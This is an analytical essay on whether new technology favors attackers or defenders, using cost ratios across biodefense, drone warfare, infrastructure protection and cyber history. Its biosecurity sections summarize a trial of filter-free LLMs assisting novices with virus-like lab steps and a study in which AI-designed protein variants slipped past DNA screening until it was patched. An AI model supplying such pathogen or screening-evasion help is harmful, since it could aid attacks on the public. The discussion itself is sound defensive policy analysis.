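Illness and lost production cost far more than any of these defenses. In about a year, COVID-19 killed more than 400,000 Americans and cost the economy trillions of dollars, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2021), a group of former officials and other experts.

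The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that put the chance of a future pandemic at 4 to 11 percent or more over 20 years, or roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percent a year. If a pandemic costs the United States $2 trillion, the expected loss is $4 billion to $12 billion a year, not counting the value of lives. Defenses that cost $1.7 billion a year would pay for themselves if they prevented 15 to 42 percent of that loss, depending on the estimate. Because these estimates are based on past outbreaks, they leave out any added risk from engineered pathogens, which would strengthen the case for spending.

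### Why defenses against any pathogen matter more

Most vaccines and drugs work against one or a few pathogens. If a stockpile for one pathogen cost $500 million, covering 1,500 pathogens would cost $750 billion, and an attacker could still use one that wasn't covered. RAND considers stockpiled drugs unlikely to work against new pathogens, especially those engineered to resist them.

*The four pillars* argues that a pathogen must enter the body to do harm, and that the lungs are the hardest route to protect because people can treat their water and cook their food but can't stop breathing. A respirator can protect the lungs even when no one knows which pathogen is in the air. A pathogen must also spread widely to cause a catastrophe, which creates a chance to detect it through sequencing.

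This difference becomes more important if AI makes it cheaper to design new pathogens. Each new design could require another vaccine, so the cost of specific defenses would rise with the number of designs. But the same respirators and filters would work against many of them. AI could therefore sharply raise the cost ratio θ for an owner who relies on drugs for specific pathogens, while barely changing it for one who relies on clean air.

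General defenses are also useful against natural disease, and respirators protect workers from wildfire smoke. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, whose author admits to a possible bias from having worked on germ-killing ultraviolet light, suggests that general defenses may also discourage attacks, because attackers may not try if they expect to be stopped. This is deterrence by denial. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 report led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, proposes a national strategy under that name.

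General defenses also have limits. Patel and colleagues considered a pathogen that grows and persists in the environment, against which workers might need fully enclosed suits and everyone would need filtered shelters. According to *The four pillars*, a suit with its own air supply costs at least $50 per person per day over six months, compared with 10 to 50 cents for a reusable respirator. At $50 a day, equipping 16 million workers for 180 days would cost $144 billion, or about half a percent of American output. Patel and colleagues recommend testing prototypes of the shelters first, because there are still basic questions about how well they would work.

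### Whether AI gives novices the missing skill

AI could weaken the main barrier to attack if it taught beginners to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus.

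Four participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) without it, so the difference could easily be luck. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further before they got stuck.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a whole attack became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the average cost of a success in the earlier example would fall from $500 million to about $357 million. At the top of the range, it would fall to about $191 million. Either change would help attackers, but much less than one might expect from the models' scores on written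 biology tests.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Before it began, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of people without AI and 40.4 percent of people with it would finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. The participants received a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. A real novice would face more obstacles, which AI might or might not help overcome. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and people may have become better at using AI since then. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching a technique teaches it better than reading about it. AI that could watch a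 user's work and correct it might therefore help more than the models in the trial.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is weak evidence about what trained people can do with AI, or about the models of late 2026. In *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense calls for repeatable trials of this kind, which would show whether the effect is growing.

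### A gap in DNA screening and its repair

AI can also help people who already have laboratory skills by designing new versions of known proteins, which screening software may miss if it looks for close matches to known threats. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins on a computer and ran them through four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Study* reports. The systems missed thousands of the variants.

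The researchers then worked with the screening providers to update the software. The updated software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The team does not know how the proteins would behave in reality, so some of those it missed may be harmless.

The repair is encouraging for defenders because a few companies could make it in software, without reaching every hospital or household. But the researchers found this gap before any known attacker used it, and defenders can't count on that every time. Screening software also needs to recognize designs that nobody has made yet. A comment that the Science Media Centre published alongside the study calls predicting such proteins a significant future challenge. The companies will have to keep paying for updates as design tools improve.

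### How AI helps defenders

The Commission wants the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, developing drugs and vaccines, and tracing engineered organisms. IFP expects AI to analyze billions of genetic sequences a day, which would make large-scale monitoring practical. *The four pillars* argues that detection should favor defenders in the long run, because checking whether something is dangerous tends to be easier than designing it. The screening study's results give that argument some support, but only after the researchers had found and repaired the gap.

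Models that design proteins can also speed up the response to a new disease, and an article in Lawfare argues that shutting them down would therefore weaken American defenses. However, design is only one step in producing a vaccine. Suppose design takes one month, and testing, approval and manufacturing take another 11. If AI cut the design time to a day, people would still wait 11 months for the vaccine. Faster trials and factories that are ready to start would save more time.

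### Tying biodefense budgets to AI progress

If AI keeps making attacks easier, a fixed biodefense budget may become too small. Red Queen Bio, a company that develops treatments against engineered threats, advocates "defensive co-scaling", or building up biological defenses as fast as AI capabilities grow.

Raising spending in step with AI capabilities suits some defenses better than others. Screening software, model testing and drug design have to keep up with new AI tools, and more computing power helps with all three. But the number of respirators needed depends on the number of workers. If AI capabilities doubled every year and the whole $1.7 billion budget doubled with them, it would reach $54 billion after five years, and much of the increase would go to equipment that nobody needed. A better rule would pay for the physical stockpile now and let only the budgets for screening, model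 testing and drug design grow with AI capabilities.

Governments could wait to spend more until tests show that AI has made attacks easier. This would avoid waste if the danger grew slowly, but it could leave workers unprotected when they first need respirators and filters. Even RAND's quickest plan for this equipment allows a year to get ready.

AI companies could pay part of the cost. A charge of 0.3 percent on $500 billion of AI investment would raise $1.5 billion, most of the yearly total in the example. As with liability, companies that add to a danger would help pay for it. But a flat charge would also fall on companies whose models can't help with biology, and one country's charge would miss developers elsewhere.

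*You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt. 1* argues that people who worry about catastrophic risks focus too much on defensive technology and neglect the political institutions that maintain alliances, investigate threats and stop attackers. Early detection and stockpiles are cheap enough that a country could afford both them and better institutions. The objection applies more strongly to a budget that grows automatically with AI.

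### Who pays for protection that everyone shares

Private companies can sell some biodefense, but much of it protects people who don't pay. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an essay on the future of biosecurity, questions the business model of three start-ups in the field, which had raised $30 million, $15 million and $4 million. Government agencies usually buy such work, but the 2026 American budget proposal would have cut $361 million from BARDA, the agency that pays for developing vaccines and drugs against public health emergencies.

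Countries face the same problem with each other. Suppose a detection system costs $100 million a year and prevents $1 billion of expected losses worldwide. A country that receives 4 percent of the benefit gains only $40 million, so it won't build the system alone. A country that receives 25 percent gains $250 million and might build it even if nobody else contributed. Smaller countries could then benefit without paying, as long as the country that built the system shared its warnings.

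Detection and vaccine research come close to Varian's best-shot case, in which the strongest contributor matters most. DNA screening and outbreak containment are closer to his weakest-link case, because one careless company or country can put the rest at risk. Rich countries may gain more by paying for better screening and laboratories abroad than by adding more protection at home.

Respirators are easier to pay for because most of the benefit goes to the people who wear them and their employers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that an infected employee can cost an employer $340 a day. Respirators that cost $3 a year each pay for themselves if they prevent one day of illness a year for every 113 workers. The Federation suggests that the American government require organizations that receive emergency-preparedness money to keep at least one reusable respirator for each critical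 employee.

Such a rule could also maintain stockpiles after politicians lose interest. Many American states began discarding protective equipment bought in 2020 as it expired. White House interest in leading on biosecurity has repeatedly risen and fallen over nearly 30 years, according to the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR 2026). A defense that costs 0.006 percent of output is affordable, but a government that cuts it saves money immediately and may not see the harm for decades.

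## AI, drones and the cost of physical defense

An army has to pay again for each drone it shoots down, whereas a respirator can protect a worker for years. Military analysts use the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop one incoming weapon divided by what that weapon cost. Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies up to 2,000 kilometers and explodes on impact. If a Shahed costs $35,000, the ratio is about 86 when Ukraine stops it with a $3 million Patriot missile and about 0.07 when Ukraine uses a $2,300 interceptor drone.

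The $35,000 figure comes from *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington. Estimates range from $20,000 to $80,000, and Phenomenal World (2026) criticizes the unscientific way analysts usually arrive at them. At any price in that range, the Patriot's ratio would still be far above 1 and the interceptor drone's far below 1.

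The cost-exchange ratio covers only part of what the cost ratio θ measures. A defender also pays for radars, crews and weapons at places that nobody attacks, so θ can be high even when each shot is cheap.

### When an expensive shot is worth it

Firing a $1 million missile at a $35,000 drone makes sense if the drone would otherwise have done more than $1 million of damage. In the opening weekend of its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, Iran launched 541 drones at the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which said it had stopped 506 of them, according to Middle East Eye. Kelly Grieco, an air power specialist at the Stimson Center, estimated that the drones cost Iran $11 million to $27 million. According to Black Country Radio's *Iran war*, she put the average cost of stopping each one at $500,000 to $1.5 million, or $253 million to $759 million for the 506.

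CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* (2026) estimated that repairing or replacing 122 damaged structures at American bases in the region would cost $2.2 billion to $5.1 billion, or $18 million to $42 million each. The table uses $18 million as a rough value for a target. It also assumes that missiles cost $1 million per drone stopped, and that interceptor drones cost $2,300 each and succeed 60 percent of the time. Ukrainian officials claim a success rate above 60 percent, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026).

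| | Missiles | Interceptor drones |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per drone stopped | $1,000,000 | $3,800 |
| Cost-exchange ratio | 29 | 0.11 |
| Cost of stopping 506 drones | $506 million | $1.9 million |
| Buildings the defense must save to pay for itself | 28 | 1 |

At $1 million per interception, the missiles were worth firing if the 506 drones would otherwise have destroyed at least 28 such buildings, or one for every 18 drones. That seems plausible, since CSIS found that Iran's strikes on the bases were precise. If each interception had taken a $4 million Patriot, the threshold would have been about 112 buildings. Counting the deaths the defense prevented would lower both thresholds.

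Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* objects that the cost-exchange ratio ignores the attacks that air defense deters. Enemy bombers stay away from American bases because long-range missiles would shoot them down. Deterrence is a good reason to own expensive missiles, but not to fire them at drones when something cheaper would work, since the missiles deter bombers only while the defender still has some left.

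### When the missiles run out first

If Iran had kept up the pace of that weekend for a month, the UAE would have needed to stop about 7,600 drones. Stopping them at $1 million each would have cost the UAE $7.6 billion, while the drones would have cost Iran less than $300 million. Supply would have been a bigger problem than money. American factories make 137 AIM-9X missiles a month, by CSIS's count, and a ground-launched version costs slightly over $1 million. At that production rate, replacing 7,600 missiles would take more than four years.

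Tom Karako, who directs missile defense research at CSIS, told Fox News in *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses* that having enough interceptors matters even more than having cheap ones. The United States owned an estimated 534 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles, before Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. It reportedly used more than 150 in that war, according to CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*. Factories had delivered none since August 2023 and were due to resume deliveries by April 2027.

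The US Navy had faced a similar problem in the Red Sea since late 2023, when its ships began defending merchant vessels from the Houthi movement in Yemen. The Navy shot down cheap drones with missiles that cost around $2 million each.

Cheap interceptors have not solved the problem of ballistic missiles, which fly much faster than drones. An Iranian ballistic missile costs $1 million to $2 million and a Patriot interceptor $4 million to $5 million, so the defender spends 2 to 5 times as much as the attacker even if the first shot hits.

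The UAE reported detecting 1,422 drones by 8 March and intercepting 1,342 of them, or 94 percent, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). The government then began to share less information. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the United States had not independently verified the Gulf states' figures, though Ukraine has achieved similar rates when it had enough interceptors.

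A high interception rate can still leave a lot of damage. The coalition stopped up to 90 percent of the missiles and drones aimed at American bases, yet CSIS estimates that the rest did $4 billion to $9.4 billion of damage. Crowded skies also led Kuwait's air defenses to shoot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake.

### Cheap defenses in Ukraine, and Russia's faster drones

Russia launched more than 14,700 attack drones at Ukraine between September 2022 and December 2024, and fewer than 10 percent hit their targets. Ukrainian crews shot many down with heavy machine guns or sent them off course with false satellite navigation signals. Russia still paid only about $350,000 for each target it struck with drones. Its most cost-effective missile got through 95 percent of the time but cost about $1 million per target. The missile carries a much larger warhead, so it is better against targets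 that a small explosion would not destroy.

Ukraine then developed interceptor drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into an incoming drone, and built more than 100,000 of them in 2025. Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May 2026, but Ukraine's interception rate peaked at around 95 percent, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026).

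Russia responded by building drones with jet engines. Propeller-driven Shaheds fly at up to about 185 kilometers an hour, while the newest jet models can reach 500 or 600. Ukraine's fastest interceptors typically reach only 300 to 400. Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks* reports that launches of the faster drones rose from about 450 in June to 2,850 in August. When Ukraine tested new interceptors in July, many were hard to control and some crashed.

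Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that jet-powered drones threaten the cheap layer of defense that keeps the rest affordable. Many of these drones also resist false navigation signals, so fighter aircraft have had to do much of the intercepting. The fighters are short of missiles, and some pilots have had to use cannons and risk flying into debris.

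In October, 34 percent of Russia's jet drones got through, compared with 11 percent of its propeller drones. Jets therefore gave Russia more successful flights for its money if each cost less than about three times as much as a propeller drone. The last column of the table gives this break-even price, assuming a propeller drone costs $35,000.

| 2026 | Propeller drones stopped | Jet drones stopped | Break-even price of a jet drone |
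|---|---|---|---|
| October | 89% | 66% | $108,000 |
| 1–10 November | 91% | 83% | $67,000 |
| 22–28 November | 91% | 77% | $88,000 |

The October figures come from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), and the November figures come from Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs* and UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. All three rely on Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in reporting success. The late November figure for propeller drones also includes decoys. In an interview reported at the end of November, President Zelensky said that Ukraine was stopping about 70 percent of jet drones (UA.News, *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones*, 2026).

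Because jet-powered drones cost more and are harder to build, Russia launched fewer drones overall, under 5,000 in July. But more of them got through. If Ukraine stopped 95 percent of the 7,500 drones launched in May, about 375 got past its defenses that month, compared with 1,614 in October.

Near the front, even an interceptor drone can cost more than its target. Ukraine says it stopped 91 percent of the 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones that Russia launched between 29 October and 4 November. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) prices a basic Molniya at about $1,500 and a Lancet at up to $68,000. With the same $2,300 interceptor and 60 percent success rate, the cost-exchange ratio is about 2.6 against a basic Molniya and 0.06 against a $68,000 Lancet. Ukraine's General Staff did not say which weapons it used, so the real ratios are unknown.

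Other militaries also want cheaper munitions. In April 2026, BAE Systems announced that a British Typhoon fighter had test-fired a small guided rocket at a ground target, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* (2026). Ukraine is testing guided missiles that one of its air force commanders says will cost much less than the jet drones they are meant to stop.

### What AI has changed so far

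Ukraine's Delta software already combines data from radars, microphones and cameras, so that defense crews can see on one screen what is coming and who should respond. Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses* reports that Ukraine also uses AI and jamming to steer drones into narrow corridors where interceptors have a better chance of catching them. The article gives no figures for how much this helps, and jet drones are making it harder to catch drones this way.

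AI could help attackers most by letting a drone finish its flight without a radio link. A pilot usually steers a small drone by watching its video, and a jammer can cut the link. One jammer can stop many drones for little more than the cost of stopping one. If a drone can recognize its target and steer itself, the defender has to shoot it down, and the cost of defense rises with every drone. Modern War Institute argues that advances in jamming, deception and air defense are matching gains in drone autonomy. But autonomy makes jamming the radio link less effective, so the other methods would have to make up the difference.

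Drones can get around jamming with AI or by trailing a thin optical fiber that carries the pilot's signals. American marines tested fiber-linked drones in January 2026.

CSIS says that onboard AI lets interceptor drones recognize targets, navigate through jamming and divide targets among a swarm, but it gives no figures on how well these functions work in combat. Some of Russia's most accurate strikes appear to depend on human operators. Ukrainian officials and military analysts believe that one manually guided the jet drone that hit the headquarters of Ukraine's security service in September 2026. A Ukrainian interceptor commander told Reuters that Russia is deploying drones that speed up automatically when they detect something approaching. This feature could be useful even if the software is simple.

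AI may help defenders most by letting slow interceptors hit fast drones head-on. An interceptor flying at 400 kilometers an hour can't catch a jet drone flying at 500, but it can meet one coming toward it. The two approach each other at 250 meters per second, so a steering delay of a tenth of a second could cause a miss of up to 25 meters, and software can react faster than a pilot. Ukraine's air force says that both automated guidance and human pilots have achieved head-on interceptions, but that the technology needs more work before wide use.

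Automation could also reduce the need for trained crews. Ukraine has more than 1,000 crews for interceptor drones, and manufacturers say that building enough of the new models and training pilots for them could take up to six months. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, said AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. Ukraine's experience fits that view. Its interceptors worked because it had also trained crews and connected them to a shared picture of the sky.

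### Do drones favor attack?

Before these wars, many analysts expected drones to favor attackers. They argued that drones could slip past air defenses, give poor countries the kind of air power that only rich ones had, and make close combat unnecessary. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) disputed all three claims in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*.

Calcara and colleagues' argument starts from a change in air warfare in the 1960s, when better sensors and guided missiles made it likely that an enemy could destroy anything it could find. Since then, success has depended on finding the enemy while staying hidden. This is hard for air defenders, because a radar gives away its position when it searches the sky, and even harder for attacking aircraft. Drones face the same dangers as other aircraft, and they need skilled crews and expensive support to survive them. They tested this argument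 on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that it fitted all three.

They studied large drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at takeoff, and the war in Ukraine has supported their conclusions about this class. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in Lawfare estimated a 90 percent chance that Russian air defenses would shoot down the American Gray Eagle.

Small drones are also easy to shoot down, as the interception rates show, but Russia can afford to lose nine out of ten. A drone built for a single flight doesn't need to evade defenses on the way home. Calcara and colleagues were right that drones are vulnerable, but cheap drones can still favor attack when the aim is to damage buildings.

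The evidence on whether drones help weaker countries is mixed. Iran forced much richer opponents to spend heavily, but CSIS found little sign that its strikes materially restricted American operations. Ukraine has used drones effectively against a larger enemy, and it has the trained crews and supporting systems that Calcara and colleagues considered necessary.

Drones have made ground attacks harder. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains that an army needs to gather its troops to take a position, but gathered troops are an easy target for cheap drones. Suppose 20 soldiers must reach an enemy trench to capture it. If each has an 80 percent chance of getting there, the attacker must send 25. If drones cut that chance to 40 percent, the attacker must send 50, and the larger group is easier to spot. The defender's troops must also hide from drones, but they don't have to cross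 open ground.

Tsiporah Fried describes drones as a revolution in battlefield tactics and cites an estimate that the two armies in Ukraine use 10,000 a day. *Drone Hype and Airpower Amnesia*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also says small drones have reshaped ground combat, but argues that they have changed air warfare much less. Amos Fox, cited in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, goes too far when he calls drones strategically irrelevant in long land campaigns because they can't take or hold territory. A weapon that stops the enemy from taking territory can decide a land war.

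Drones favor the defender when the attacker wants to take land, but they favor the attacker when the aim is to destroy things. A country may therefore become harder to conquer and still have to spend more on protecting its cities.

### Power stations, airports and data centers

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking and payments.

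Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that a fire or power failure in one won't stop the others. The attack knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once. Separate zones protect against accidents that happen independently, but an enemy can strike several zones on the same day.

Russia has attacked power systems, railways, post offices, shopping centers and telephone networks in Ukraine. The Gulf states depend on desalination plants for drinking water, and Semafor warns that attacks on those plants or on power plants could make the region effectively uninhabitable. Iran struck near civilian aviation facilities in Qatar. Drones can also close an airport without attacking it. Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for almost four hours in September 2025 after people reported seeing drones nearby.

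Few owners of sites like data centers and water plants have budgeted for air defense. Suppose a site needs six people on duty at all times, which takes about 25 employees. At $60,000 each, they cost $1.5 million a year. If radar and software cost another $1 million and the site uses 200 interceptor drones, the total is about $3 million. A data center with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.6 percent of that on air defense, while a local water plant with $10 million would spend 30 percent. The interceptors account for less than a sixth of the total, so lowering their price would hardly help the water plant.

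Neighboring sites could share the radar and crews, but they would face free riding and displacement. National air defense avoids both problems, though a government with too few interceptors must still decide which sites to leave exposed. Ukraine has tried combining the two approaches. In November 2025, its government said companies running critical infrastructure could join the national air defense system, according to a headline in UNN's *In November, air defense forces destroyed over 9.7 thousand enemy air targets* (2025).

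Some owners can reduce their exposure to attack without shooting anything down. A bank can keep a copy of its records in another country and switch to it after an attack. A city can store a few days' drinking water, but if its only desalination plant would take months to repair, it has to defend the plant or build a second one.

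## How well the direction of change can be predicted

Many analysts expected drones to favor attackers. They were right about attacks on cities, but drones have made ground attacks harder. Earlier forecasts about new weapons also often failed because people understood what a machine could do but misjudged how armies would use it or how quickly the other side would adapt.

### Forecasts before the two world wars

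The leaders who expected a short war in 1914 were generalizing from Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870. But Prussia had been much better prepared than its opponents. In 1914 both sides had large reserves and could bring them up by rail faster than an attacker could advance on foot.

The political scientist Keir Lieber disputes part of this account. He argues that German generals expected a long, costly war and were willing to fight it anyway. If he is right, some of the people who started the war predicted its course better than historians used to think. France later made the opposite mistake. It built the Maginot Line because it expected another slow defensive war, and in 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks by attacking farther north.

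In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". In 1937 British officials estimated that a 60-day air war would kill 600,000 people and wound 1.2 million, according to *The expected holocaust* (2008), a post on the history blog Airminded. Under estimates from about 1938, Germany would drop 3,500 tons of bombs on London on the first day and 700 tons a day after that. In the most pessimistic version, each ton would kill 24 people and seriously wound another 24. Over 60 days, that comes to 44,800 tons of bombs and about 2.15 million casualties. Britain's actual civilian casualties from bombing over the whole war were about a tenth of that.

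The largest error was in the damage each bomb would do. Germany dropped about 58,000 tonnes of bombs on Britain in 1940 and 1941, more than the officials had expected in 60 days. The Blitz, the nine months of heaviest bombing, killed 41,480 people, or less than one person per tonne.

British planners were just as wrong about their own bombers. They calculated that 3,000 flights against 45 German power and coking plants would paralyze the country's war production, with the loss of 176 aircraft. In practice, crews struggled to find such targets, and 66 flights per plant would have been far too few to destroy them.

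Baldwin spoke during a short period when large bombers could outperform the fighters sent to stop them. Engineers soon used the same advances to build faster fighters. His forecast also helped make itself wrong by adding to the fear of bombing, which gave Britain a reason to pay for radar and fighters. Strong defenses could then stop bombers by day, but most still got through at night.

### Early claims about cyberspace

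CSBA, a defense research group in Washington, compared cyber weapons to air power in the 1930s. Countries had used aircraft in the First World War and in smaller conflicts, but no major power had used its full air force against another advanced state. Forecasters had equally little evidence about full-scale cyberwar, and many American officials concluded that attackers would have the advantage.

Smythe argues in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* that these officials exaggerated the threat and treated very different operations as the same. Spying on a network or briefly disrupting it can be fairly easy, but doing lasting damage to an opponent's systems requires much more skill, and Smythe thinks the costs and benefits of such operations favor the defender.

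The best-known attempt to use cost figures to test whether cyber operations favor the attacker concerns Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, concluded that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months and probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran. The largest expense was intelligence, because the attackers had to learn how Iranian engineers ran the centrifuges, and much of that knowledge was not on any computer.

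According to Slayton's summary of the results in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran tens of millions. If the figures were $300 million and $30 million, Iran spent 10 cents for each dollar the attackers spent. That figure is not the cost ratio θ, because Iran's defenses failed and a successful defense might have cost more.

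Despite its high cost, the attack may have been a good investment. Slayton estimated that each side valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so even a one-month delay could have been worth about $800 million to the attackers. She concluded that neither side was likely to have focused on costs.

Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed the study for ISSF, an online forum on international security, thought the benefits of such attacks deserved more attention than the cost of one enormous operation. Stuxnet disproves the claim that attack is always cheaper in cyberspace, though it is a poor guide to the cost of ransomware. Slayton argues that the balance makes sense only for a particular operation between particular opponents.

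### Why cost estimates disagree

*Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012), an earlier master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reached the opposite result about Stuxnet. Malone estimated that Iran had spent about seven times as much as the attackers.

| Estimate | Attack | Defense | Defense per $1 of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malone | $4.7 million | $34.3 million | $7.30 |
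| Slayton | Hundreds of millions | Tens of millions | Roughly $0.10 |

The two estimates of Iran's defensive spending are similar, so nearly all the disagreement is about the cost of the attack. Malone counted four years' pay for ten people, their computers, one centrifuge for testing and an extra 25 percent for secrecy. He did not separately price the human spying, which Slayton considered very expensive. If the attack cost $300 million, his ratio would fall from 7.3 to 0.11.

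Even Malone's defense figure is a rough guess. He averaged three estimates of Iran's nuclear budget, which ranged from $224 million to $826 million. He then assumed that Iran spent the same fraction of that budget on protection as an American nuclear agency did.

Ratios also depend on which costs an analyst compares. Malone found that a company spent $1.32 on defense for each dollar spent by one low-cost attacker. When he compared all American companies with all the attackers he thought they faced, the figure was about $131. His figure for the 2007 attacks on Estonia was $424, because he compared $72,000 for a few weeks' rent of hijacked computers with a full year of security spending by the government and several companies. That spending also protected them against many other threats. None of these figures measures how much more an owner would have to spend to offset one more dollar spent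 on attack.

Published estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by a factor of a million. Lohn takes this range from RAND's *Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Risk Management Are Not Simply Additive*, which he co-wrote. Some of the variation is real, since renting hijacked computers for a day costs far less than building Stuxnet. But suppose defense costs $1 million and the estimates for attack run from $100 to $100 million. The ratio of defense cost to attack cost could then range from 10,000 to 0.01, and nobody could tell from such figures whether θ had doubled.

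Estimates of damage have the same problem. eWeek compared several older estimates of the cost of a data breach. One researcher who counted only documented costs found a median of $200,000, while the accounting firm Deloitte reached $150 million by including harms such as lost customers and damage to a company's reputation. Because such estimates disagree, *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator* (Dreyer, 2018) offers a spreadsheet in which users can change the assumptions.

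Valeriano was more hopeful that public breaches and military exercises could provide better data. Slayton replied that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost of an attack. In 2015, she asked an organizer of an American cyber defense exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organizer said nobody recorded the attempts because doing so would distract the participants.

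AI has made some of these costs easier to measure, because testers can log every attempt an AI agent makes and its cost. This let Britain's AI Security Institute report success rates for a 32-step attack. But no one was defending its test networks, so the results cover only the attack side of the ratio.

### Why technology alone does not decide the balance

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 2001 that the balance depends more on how armies use their forces than on their weapons. In March 1918, German troops broke through trench lines of a kind that had stopped most attacks for three years, partly by changing how infantry and artillery worked together. In 1940, France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, but Germany concentrated its tanks and broke through. Someone who knew only each side's equipment would not have predicted either result.

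Lieber studied railways, rifled guns, tanks and nuclear weapons, and concluded that technology neither causes wars nor prevents them. He thought power politics mattered more. His conclusion is about the causes of war, so it doesn't settle how much a new weapon can change what states spend on defense.

AI's effect on the balance is also hard to predict. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists six factors that affect whether an AI system helps attackers or defenders more. Only one of the six is what the system can do. The others include who can use it, how easily users can modify it, how its developer releases it and what safeguards it has. A forecaster who correctly predicted a model's hacking ability could still be wrong about the balance, for example if the developer gave defenders access several months before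 anyone else.

Lohn accounts for this uncertainty by making his predictions depend on how far AI progresses, from today's tools to systems that exceed what now look like hard limits. He predicts 44 effects but reaches no overall verdict.

### Tabarrok's case that the balance rarely changes

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, thinks forecasters should start by expecting little change. In his data, the share of people killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013 varied widely but had almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from pikes to nuclear weapons. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and attackers have neither taken over the internet nor disappeared from it. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold, but biological attacks did not noticeably change.

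Tabarrok also reports that American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020. This was faster than the economy grew, but he says it matched economic growth plus growth in the fraction of the economy that was online.

His explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that almost every attacker also has something to defend. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. If attack gets easier, each side gains as an attacker and loses as a defender, so neither gains much over the other. Similarly, in contest models, the improvement cancels out when all weapons become twice as effective.

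The historical record is a good reason to ask anyone who predicts an upheaval what makes the new technology different. It is weaker evidence that θ stays the same, because war deaths also depend on politics, medicine and how often countries fight. Critics of Tabarrok's argument pointed out that cannons made castles less useful, and that machine guns and barbed wire then helped defenders. Such changes can be large without affecting the average number of people killed over centuries.

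### What a stable record can hide

Stable losses can hide a rising cost of defense. Spending that grows by 4 percent a year for 40 years ends up nearly five times as high. If the economy grew by 2.5 percent a year over the same period, the share of it spent on security rose by about 80 percent. The growth of the internet may explain that rise, but the money still could not be spent on anything else.

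In the model where an owner builds defenses first, the owner's spending can rise fivefold while the number of attacks stays at zero. A historian who counted only attacks would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

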